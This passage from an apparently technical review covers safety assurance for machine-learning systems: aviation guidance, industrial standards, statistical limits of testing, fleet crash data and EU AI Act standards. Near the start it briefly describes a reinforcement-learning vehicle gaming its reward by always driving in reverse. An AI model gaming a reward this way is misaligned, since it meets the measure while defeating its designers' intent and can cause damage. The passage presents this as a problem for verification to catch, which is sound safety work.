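Imrie and colleagues adapt the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The program generates its own experience, usually in a simulator, so there is no labelled data set to inspect. Their third stage therefore produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers do not see. The four headings now apply to the simulator. For instance, its physics must be accurate and it must cover the whole environment.

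The reward also needs to be checked, because a program may earn it in ways nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle could learn to reach its destination by always driving in reverse, which might damage its load. It would still earn a high reward, so the verification team needs other measures to detect the problem.

Imrie and colleagues try the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It passed the developers' 1,000 test missions, and the verification team then ran its own tests:

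| Verification test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 starts close to the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model built from 5,000 further runs | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle violated two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage. The developers' random tests had not revealed this weakness, which supports using a separate team with its own plan.

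The other two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. The measured rate of 60.8% over 500 missions has a 95% confidence interval of about 56.5% to 65%, so the test does not establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission, and an average of 15.51 can include many missions that exceed it. The formulas printed for the mathematical model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team calculated the right quantities despite this error. An assessor would need to notice all three problems, and the argument pattern does not point to any of them.

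### Learning assurance for aircraft

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance built around learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and cope with new inputs and small disturbances.

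Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this as an extension of the development assurance that aviation already uses for software. Developers still work through a list of objectives and present evidence for each. The new objectives, which cover data and learning, require them to set and check quality requirements for their data, measure performance on independent data, and document how each version of the model was produced, from the raw data to the last training run. EASA adds these steps to the V-model as a second V, for data, training and validation, which turns the diagram into a W.

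One objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than in its tests. A textbook example is Hoeffding's inequality. If a finished model has an error rate r on n independent test images, its true error rate on images from the same source is, with 95% confidence, at most

r + √(ln 20 / 2n)

Suppose a helicopter's obstacle detector is wrong on 0.1% of 10,000 test images. The added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed limit is 1.3%, thirteen times the measured rate. Reducing the added term to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million images. Tighter formulas exist for rare errors, but all of them are valid only if the test images resemble those in flight. EASA set this objective before there was a settled way to meet it, and it supports a research project, MLEAP, that is looking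 for practical methods.

EASA also requires explanations of the model that let engineers and certifiers find its faults, and explanations of its output that let pilots act on it. If developers cannot fully explain a network, EASA expects additional safety measures.

SAE and EUROCAE use many of the same ideas in ARP6983/ED-324, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues they also considered AMLAS and UL 4600. ARP6983/ED-324 leaves the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware unchanged and adds a layer between them. This layer covers the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller onboard computer, so they must show that the converted network still performs as well as the original, a task with no close equivalent in conventional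 software.

The draft treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not qualified otherwise. SAE and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error, so a model that makes errors on a fraction of its inputs apparently still counts as correct if it stays within its thresholds.

The FAA has objected that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. It expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and to supply evidence for each:

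- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This resembles the older complaint that software standards prescribe a process on the assumption that a good product will follow. The FAA's list calls for more direct tests of the product, but the process still matters because a measurement of expected error depends on how the developers collected their test data.

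The FAA has also shown that an agency can approve a neural network without waiting for a new standard. Collins Aerospace used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The case was deliberately easy, since the network only gives advice and is rated level D, the second lowest level for aviation software. The procedure must also be repeated for each kind of application, which would become slow if many companies sought approval.

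In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues propose a more goal-based approach that uses the Overarching Properties, three general claims that could replace long lists of objectives. The first is that the developers have correctly described what the system should do, the second is that the system does it, and the third is that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. The third is the hardest to support for a trained network, because nobody can list everything it has learned.

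Guidance is less detailed for aircraft already in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of these documents, finds that practical advice on this phase remains vague or leaves the matter to developers and operators.

### Industrial systems and TS 22440

According to its scope statement, Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements for AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used as a tool to develop safety functions. Developers will use the document together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their products. BSI says that a separate part with examples will cover all types of AI unless the text specifies otherwise, and that the document includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

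TR 5469, the best available indication of the method, divides an AI system into three steps, which are collecting data, learning from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. For each step, engineers choose desirable properties, find methods that address them and derive criteria for accepting the result. They then argue that these criteria fit a general limit on risk, such as keeping it as low as reasonably practicable. For a camera that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near, the data might need to include people kneeling or carrying boxes, and the criterion might be a maximum miss rate for each posture. ISO and IEC let the developer choose the properties and numbers.

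If the committee also keeps the technology classes and usage levels, TS 22440 will be open to two criticisms that KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, made in 2022. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objects that the scheme ignores the actual risk from the complete system and its application. A network that stops a slow conveyor belt and one that stops a press could have the same usage level. KAN also notes that the technology class depends only on compliance with existing or future standards, so a technology may rank as difficult just because no committee has dealt with it yet. TS 22440 could address the first criticism by combining the scheme with integrity levels, which reflect risk.

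### What the documents exclude

The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples (supervised learning) and then freeze, as The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, also reports. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for functions that a hazard assessment places at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group has not agreed on guidance for those levels. EASA initially excludes the same two levels, so the most dangerous functions have no agreed route to approval.

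The first issue defers reinforcement learning to a second issue, even when training ends before release. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in June 2027. The first issue also excludes human factors and information security, but the working group is preparing separate reports on them.

Models that keep learning in use are the most widely excluded. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and will begin with learned AI, while TR 5469 allows learning in use only where the AI is isolated from the safety function. A goal-based standard could in principle allow a pedestrian detector that keeps learning, but the developer would have to argue that every future version will be safe.

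None of the public material on the four documents explicitly allows large pretrained models, such as an image model another company trained on billions of internet pictures. The aviation draft probably excludes most of them, because they are usually trained first on unlabelled data. A developer could retrain such a model with labelled images and call that step supervised learning, but EASA would still expect a record going back to the raw data, and the original company may not provide one.

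The position for cars and industry is less clear. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the catalogue summary of PAS 8800, refers to AI in general, and O'Brien's outline does not mention pretrained models. A carmaker could therefore try to build its pedestrian detector on a pretrained model. It could test the finished detector like any other, but it could hardly verify the model's original training data, which it has never seen. UL 4600 does not restrict the type of model, so under that standard the carmaker could argue that extensive tests make up for the missing information, and the assessor would have to decide whether they do.

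## Why assurance from data is still rare

Testing can make up for missing information about a model only if there are enough tests and the test data resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. In their 2024 survey, Ullrich and colleagues give the fullest argument that safety standards should rely much more on evidence from data.

### The argument for checking data with data

Ullrich and colleagues point out that many of a trained model's assumptions are only implicit in its data. If nearly all the training images for a pedestrian detector show dry streets in daylight, the team has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that wet streets at night look similar enough. A reviewer will not find this assumption in any document, so the team has to examine the images and compare them with what the camera records on the road.

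A finished model's behaviour also depends on the data it receives in use. Some networks that predict the movements of other road users keep a memory of recent observations, so the same observation can lead to different predictions. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for such complex systems at this stage. They also doubt that a general proof is a sensible aim, because developers use these models for relationships that are too complex to write down. They conclude that developers need evidence from data whichever safety method they choose.

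One proposed method is a loop of exploring, observing and mitigating. A team tries the model in varied conditions and observes where its performance drops. If the results confirm the assumptions, nothing has to change. If a detector performs badly in snow, the team can exclude snow from the operational design domain, or collect snowy images and retrain. The team then repeats the loop and continues to monitor the assumptions after release.

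Letting a real car explore freely among pedestrians would endanger them, so the loop starts in a simulator, where a team can safely create dangerous scenes. The car then moves to public roads, supervised by trained staff. The team gradually gives it more responsibility and uses the results to correct both the car and the simulator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already worked this way in 2024.

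The loop does not depend on the type of model, so a committee would not have to rewrite its standard whenever developers adopt a new kind of network. It is a good procedure for finding problems, but it has no rule for deciding when a team has found enough of them. Ullrich and colleagues themselves ask how an analysis of data can support reliable statements about safety, and they see no general breakthrough on this in systems theory.

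### Data in published and planned standards

Ullrich and colleagues found that committees working on AI in general paid far more attention to data than committees working on cars did. Their overview of general AI standards lists seven documents about data, one on synthetic data and six that form the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The last column of the table gives an example question a team might ask about a pedestrian detector's images.

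| Part of ISO/IEC 5259 | Subject | Status in the 2024 survey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples | Published | What do we mean by a complete data set? |
| 2 | Data quality measures | Final draft | What share of the labels is correct? |
| 3 | Management requirements and guidelines | Published | Who corrects a wrong label, and who checks the correction? |
| 4 | Process framework | About to be published | At which step do we look for missing groups of people? |
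| 5 | Governance | Enquiry draft | Does the company's management know about the gaps? |
| 6 | Ways to visualise data quality | Committee draft of a technical report | Can a reviewer see at a glance that night images are rare? |

The overview for automated vehicles also groups three documents under data, but they cover a data dictionary and map data, not training images. Judging by their titles, only two of the 102 standards in preparation, both from the car industry, seemed to feature data prominently.

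Committees writing car standards did address data from test scenarios. ISO 34502, published in 2022, provides a framework for using scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving, and related documents define the vocabulary, the description of operational design domains and the categories of scenario. A team might run hundreds of simulations of a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, varying the speed, distance and light. The results are evidence of how the car behaves, but they do not show whether the training images were adequate.

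ISO published PAS 8800, which includes a clause on data, four weeks after the survey appeared. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a team can verify a data set under PAS 8800. For example, reviewers check that each safety requirement for the data set traces back to a requirement for the AI system. The paper also lists HAZOP, a technique in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to a design to find harmful deviations. It describes HAZOP as systematic but labour-intensive and qualitative. Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants, so some of the new work on data also borrows from established safety engineering.

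The word "uncommon" now needs qualifying, because standards that regulate data have become fairly common. But few standards yet let a developer use data to establish how safe the finished product is. PAS 8800 calls for statistical tests but sets neither a miss rate nor a level of confidence. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers machine learning for any purpose, so it does not specify how many mislabelled pedestrians are acceptable in data for a car. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are exceptions that predate the survey, since both contain rules that depend on statistical evidence from use or testing.

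### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

The strongest reason for the scarcity is arithmetical. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

A team wants to show that the rate is below some target r, and has seen no failures in t hours. If the true rate were r or higher, the probability of such a clean record would be at most e^(−rt). To claim the target at confidence C, the team needs this probability to be no greater than 1 − C:

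e^(−rt) ≤ 1 − C, and therefore t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the team needs about 3.0 × 10⁷ hours of operation without a failure, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the target rate. That is about 3,400 years for one vehicle, or 3.4 years for 1,000 vehicles running without pause. If each vehicle drove for two hours a day, the 1,000 vehicles would need 41 years.

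These figures assume that the test has no failures. A single failure raises the required time from 3.0/r to about 4.7/r. A car that only just meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing the 3.0/r test without a failure, and even a car ten times better than the target would have at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

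Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before automated cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, describes a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

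Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Faster testing does not help with a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second and needs the full tenth of a second for each. The tester must also decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For a pedestrian detector, somebody would have to label the images.

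The other shortcut is a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's future reliability from its record of failures as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment and extended the trend to the reliability that aircraft need. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach that level would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

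Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more and more slowly as faults are fixed. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so programmers remove them first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

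They also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no earlier evidence of its reliability can give even odds that it will do so for another 1,000, but can be 95% sure only about the next 53 hours. A much stronger conclusion requires good reasons for confidence before the test begins.

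Makers of conventional aircraft software cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing either. Some engineers conclude that regulators are right to certify software by its development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree with this use of their argument. They point out that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on what reliability the practices recommended for a given integrity level deliver. A committee therefore has to choose between data that fall short by a known amount and methods whose effect nobody has measured. Much of the methods' appeal is probably that a normal project can carry them out.

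### From errors per image to accidents per hour

Machine-learning researchers usually report accuracy per image, while safety targets are rates per hour. A detector that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If it is correct on 99.9% of them, it makes 36 errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow only about 3 errors in a trillion images.

Most errors are harmless, because a car can usually still stop if the detector finds the pedestrian a moment later. Suppose the car is in danger only when the detector misses someone in at least four consecutive images. If the misses were independent, such a sequence would begin

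36,000 × 0.001⁴ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour

and the detector would meet the target. But consecutive images are almost identical, so errors come in runs. Suppose that after one miss there is a 90% chance of missing the next image too. The accuracy can still be 99.9%, but the 36 errors now form about 3.6 runs an hour with an average length of ten images. About 73% of these runs last for at least four images, which makes 2.6 dangerous sequences an hour. That is more than 70 million times as many as before, with the same accuracy.

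Accuracy measured on separate photographs cannot distinguish these two detectors. The team needs video from many different encounters, and it cannot count each image as a separate trial. If 10,000 test images come from 100 encounters, the evidence may be closer to 100 trials than to 10,000. Burton proposes limits on successive errors as well as on the average error rate, but a team needs suitable recordings to check those limits.

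### Unrepresentative tests

The calculation of failure-free hours also depends on representative test conditions. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another.

A large test set does not solve this problem by itself. Mohseni and colleagues cite research that found ImageNet's fixed test set, drawn from a widely used image collection, too limited to evaluate the best image classifiers reliably. In another study they cite, flawed data collection led to a systematic mismatch between the training set and the real task. A model can score well on such data by learning the same mistakes that the test set contains.

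Researchers also cannot yet say how much risk most data problems create. According to Ullrich and colleagues, it remains unclear exactly how biased data, distribution shift or poor data quality affect safety. A committee could require 99% of labels to be correct, but it could not work out from that figure how many pedestrians the detector would miss. It would therefore have little basis for choosing 99% over 98% or 99.9%.

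### Retraining and earlier evidence

When a team discovers that its detector misses wheelchair users, it will usually add images and retrain, which can change how the model behaves on everybody else. Ullrich and colleagues write that even fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model for a particular task, makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They therefore reject the idea of validating a general-purpose vision model once and reusing the result in many products.

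Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about repairs to conventional software. A bad repair can make a program less safe, with no limit to how much. To be confident that a repair has introduced no new fault, engineers would have to run the program for a long time again. On this strict view, the fleet of 1,000 cars would have to restart its 3.4 years of testing after each update, so a company that updates its software every three months would never finish.

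Developers can run the new detector on old recordings and compare its outputs with those of the previous version, so the strict view discards more evidence than necessary. This comparison works because the choice of detector does not affect what happened on the recorded street. It works less well for the whole car, because once the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The recordings also become less useful if developers repeatedly choose the model that performs best on them.

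If each car kept learning on its own, matters would be worse, because a fleet would soon contain thousands of different models. Ullrich and colleagues prefer to retrain away from the road, give every car the same update, and check the system regularly, much as German law requires periodic vehicle inspections. With fewer versions, companies would have more time to collect evidence on each, but they would still need a test they could finish between inspections.

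### Targets for software

A team with excellent data may still find no numerical target in a standard to compare them with, because such targets apply mainly to random hardware failures. IEC 61508 is a partial exception. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard's part on software recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. Another part of the standard states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

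Some functions are easier to assure from data than others. For an emergency shutdown that acts only on demand, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough for SIL 4, and engineers can often simulate that many. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 4 means fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and showing this would take 300 million hours without one. A detector that monitors the road throughout a journey is closer to the continuous case.

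ISO 21448 calls for a quantitative acceptance criterion and validation targets. The acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable, for example that the car causes no more injuries per hour than careful human drivers. A validation target is a measurable result, such as a number of hours without a dangerous event, that supports the claim that the car meets the criterion.

Burton expresses the criterion for a trained model as follows. P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion:

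Σ P(i) over inputs that the model handles safely / Σ P(i) over all inputs ≥ AC

Nobody knows P(i), the probability of input i, for open roads, so developers use the share of tested inputs that the model handles safely. This in effect treats every tested input as equally likely. Burton warns that failures are not spread evenly, and that a stricter criterion needs a more exact estimate. He would supplement the measured rate with evidence about what causes errors and how well the rest of the system catches them.

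Validation targets work well when a human provides most of the protection. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because an attentive driver will correct nearly every gentle drift. About 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate this rate, so ten cars driving 300 hours each could provide data-driven assurance under an ordinary car standard. If the driver is allowed to look away, the tolerable failure rate is far lower and the required test is proportionally longer.

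### Evidence from components and simulation

Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety only by driving it. They describe how BMW avoided this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system's narrow operational design domain reduces the number of situations to test. The team measures how each component performs under different conditions and combines the results in a simulation that draws traffic situations at random. A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties affect the estimated risk most, so the team knows where to collect more data.

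Their calculation for three sensors, however, assumes independent failures. If fog blinds both the camera and the lidar in one of every 10,000 encounters, the car fails at least that often, which is about nine times the calculated rate. The team would probably not notice, because its 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such fog. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar result from experiments with separately written programs. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. BMW's framework includes an analysis of dependent performance, but rare causes that affect several sensors at once are the hardest to find in a small sample.

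Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous cases much more often than they occur in reality, then reduce their weight in the result. Suppose a pedestrian runs out between parked cars at night in one of every 10,000 encounters. A team simulates 10,000 of these cases, and the car hits the pedestrian in 50. This type of accident then contributes

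50/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per encounter

Ordinary random testing would need about two million encounters to produce one such collision. However, if people run out twice as often as the team assumed, the real risk is twice as high, and the simulation results will not show the error.

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible on simulated hardware. The main doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each response is correct. For cars, that equipment includes the rendered scenes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer statistical foundations for scenario testing, including rules for when to stop and ways to estimate the remaining risk. The loop that Ullrich and colleagues propose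 has much the same gaps.

### Monitors for unfamiliar data

An out-of-distribution monitor compares what the camera records with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It can check an assumption while the car is driving, such as that the road is free of snow. If the alarm goes off, the car can slow down or ask the driver to take over, so a distribution shift doesn't have to lead to an accident.

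Such monitors also make errors. If one checks 10 images a second and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000, it will interrupt the journey 3.6 times an hour. A less sensitive monitor will miss more real problems. Some monitors rely on the network's own confidence, but Mohseni and colleagues say this does not fully represent the network's uncertainty and cannot guarantee that the monitor will predict a failure. The network can also miss something in an image that looks entirely familiar, such as a wheelchair user crossing an ordinary street in good light.

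The monitor therefore needs a safety argument of its own, and the evidence for it is hard to collect. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, engineers can often see afterwards whether that was right. If it brakes and no accident follows, they cannot tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model of how the car and other road users would have behaved.

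### Conservative Bayesian inference and proven-in-use rules

Testing takes so long partly because the calculation leaves out everything else engineers know about a system. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a starting belief, but an assessor can rarely justify a belief about every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with them.

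For example, an assessor might have initial confidence c that a car's failure rate is no more than a tenth of the target r. In the worst case, the remaining belief lies just above the target. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target is at least

c·e^(−rt/10) / (c·e^(−rt/10) + (1 − c)·e^(−rt))

With a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and an initial confidence of 90%, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 8.3 million hours, compared with 30 million hours under the earlier formula. With an initial confidence of 50%, it takes about 33 million hours, so the method saves no time.

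The benefit therefore depends on the evidence for the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far a good record with a development method can support one. If the method has succeeded in all of n comparable projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion about it, the chance of success in the next project is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If eight out of eight earlier products met a reliability target, that would justify 90% confidence that the next one will too. But someone must have verified that those eight met the target, which requires the long tests that the assessor hoped to avoid. The projects must also be comparable, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products. This is a particular problem for trained models because developers change their methods so often.

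Salako and Muhammad find another weakness in the records themselves. A log may record that a monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, but not whether each failure was needless braking or a missed danger. They prove bounds on the confidence such records can justify, and show that attempts to use them cautiously can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Their calculations assume that the decisions are independent and that engineers have judged each one correctly, though they discuss ways to test for independence.

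ISO 26262 has long let carmakers take credit for a component's good service history under its proven-in-use rule. At ASIL D, the carmaker must use that history to show with 70% confidence that the component causes fewer than one relevant incident per billion hours. By the earlier formula, this requires about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take three years to accumulate that many hours.

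The rule suits a mass-produced part whose design and use stay much the same, such as a brake controller. A pedestrian detector retrained several times a year would rarely qualify. Its failures may also go unreported. A broken brake controller usually leads to a repair and a record of the fault, but a driver may never notice that the detector missed someone who had already stepped back onto the pavement.

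### Evidence from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis now provide evidence about complete systems in ordinary traffic. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers driverless journeys in four American cities up to January 2025. Compared with the study's estimate for human drivers on similar roads, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse.

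This is good evidence that the cars reduced injuries on the roads where they operated. It covers the detector, planning software, brakes and company procedures together, and it does not depend on a simulator. Outsiders can also check many of the crashes against the reports Waymo must file with the federal road safety agency. The comparison with humans is less certain because police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so the researchers had to adjust for them. The figure for serious injuries is less affected by this underreporting, but it is based on very few crashes.

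The study covers too few miles to establish much about deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles would involve about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo's cars have driven much further since then, so this limit will gradually matter less for Waymo, but a smaller company would still face it.

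The distance also covers many versions of the software. The average could hide one version that was worse than the rest, and a good average does not guarantee that the next version will be as safe. The results also do not apply directly to a city with more snow or to another company's cars. An assessor of a single pedestrian detector would learn little from them, because a low crash rate does not show how often the radar or another driver compensated for a miss.

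Safety performance indicators under UL 4600 can fill some of this gap, since they count events such as late detections that occur far more often than injuries. This lets a company notice a worse version within days or weeks. But the company can use an indicator to predict injuries only if it has shown how the two are related, which again requires crash data or a trusted simulation.

Fleet evidence also arrives only after the cars are on the road, while a regulator has to decide beforehand. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and others in which a company first releases a small fleet, so that the total risk stays low even if the cars are worse than expected. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives a lower limit on the probability that the fleet will operate without a failure over a fixed future period. As safe driving accumulates, this limit rises and the company can add cars.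 Related work carries some confidence over from one software version to the next, if the developers can justify assuming that the update improved the system.

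## The European Union's AI Act standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, states its duties in broad terms and relies on standards bodies to work out the details. Their committees have to turn words like "accuracy" and "robustness" into requirements with legal effect, although researchers still disagree about how to measure these properties. Car and aircraft regulators can compare a new product with decades of technical rules, but the Act also covers products with little such history, such as software that sorts job applications.

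### From a legal duty to a standard

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. As National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, some of these are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. But the Act leaves the requirements for cars mostly to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

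The AI Act requires software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, for example, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no maximum miss rate and does not specify which patients the test images must include. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, objects in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies cannot know what a term such as "risk management" means in law until a standards body has defined it.

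Since 1985, the EU has put essential requirements in the law and technical details in standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. These are two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

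According to the European Commission, when a provider follows a cited standard, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the product does not comply. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to duties in the Act.

Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is safer because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For most high-risk systems, the provider also does its own conformity assessment, which Corporate Europe Observatory considers a victory for industry lobbying. The standard may then provide the only detailed criteria that anyone applies before the product goes on sale.

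The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data sets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards do not cover general-purpose AI models, for which the EU has a voluntary code of practice.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. That allowed 23 months for all ten areas, while ISO plans 24 or 36 months for a single standard. The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so for the first 14 months the committee's experts were writing requirements to match a draft law that legislators could still change.

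In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the main problems concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

A second request replaced the first in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that month, which left no time for the Commission to assess the standards and cite them. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee to national officials, mentions the technical complexity of the work and the time needed to reach consensus. It adds that many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

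In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft could also skip the formal vote if it had a positive result in the public enquiry.

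Legislators then postponed the duties themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. It gives providers of systems on the list of sensitive uses an extra 16 months to comply, until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the deadline is now 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Mondaq reports that the lack of standards and guidance had made the August 2026 date unrealistic for many businesses. The late standards thus contributed to the postponement, although National Law Review stresses that the core requirements stayed the same.

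### A standard for organising the work

CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. This was 15 months after the first deadline and shortly before the second. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. It applied from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

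EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for providers of AI in any sector. The company with the skin-cancer software, for example, would have to decide who may approve a new version, how staff test it, and how they handle reports of missed cancers.

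*Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The separate duty of accuracy covers whether the software finds enough cancers, so a company that follows the standard still has to demonstrate this by other means.

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and adopting it would have saved time. The Commission found it unsuitable because its overall objective and its understanding of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so losing a contract can count as a risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as safety engineering does. A company that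 makes cancer-detection software could therefore manage its business risks well and still pay too little attention to patients whose cancers the software misses.

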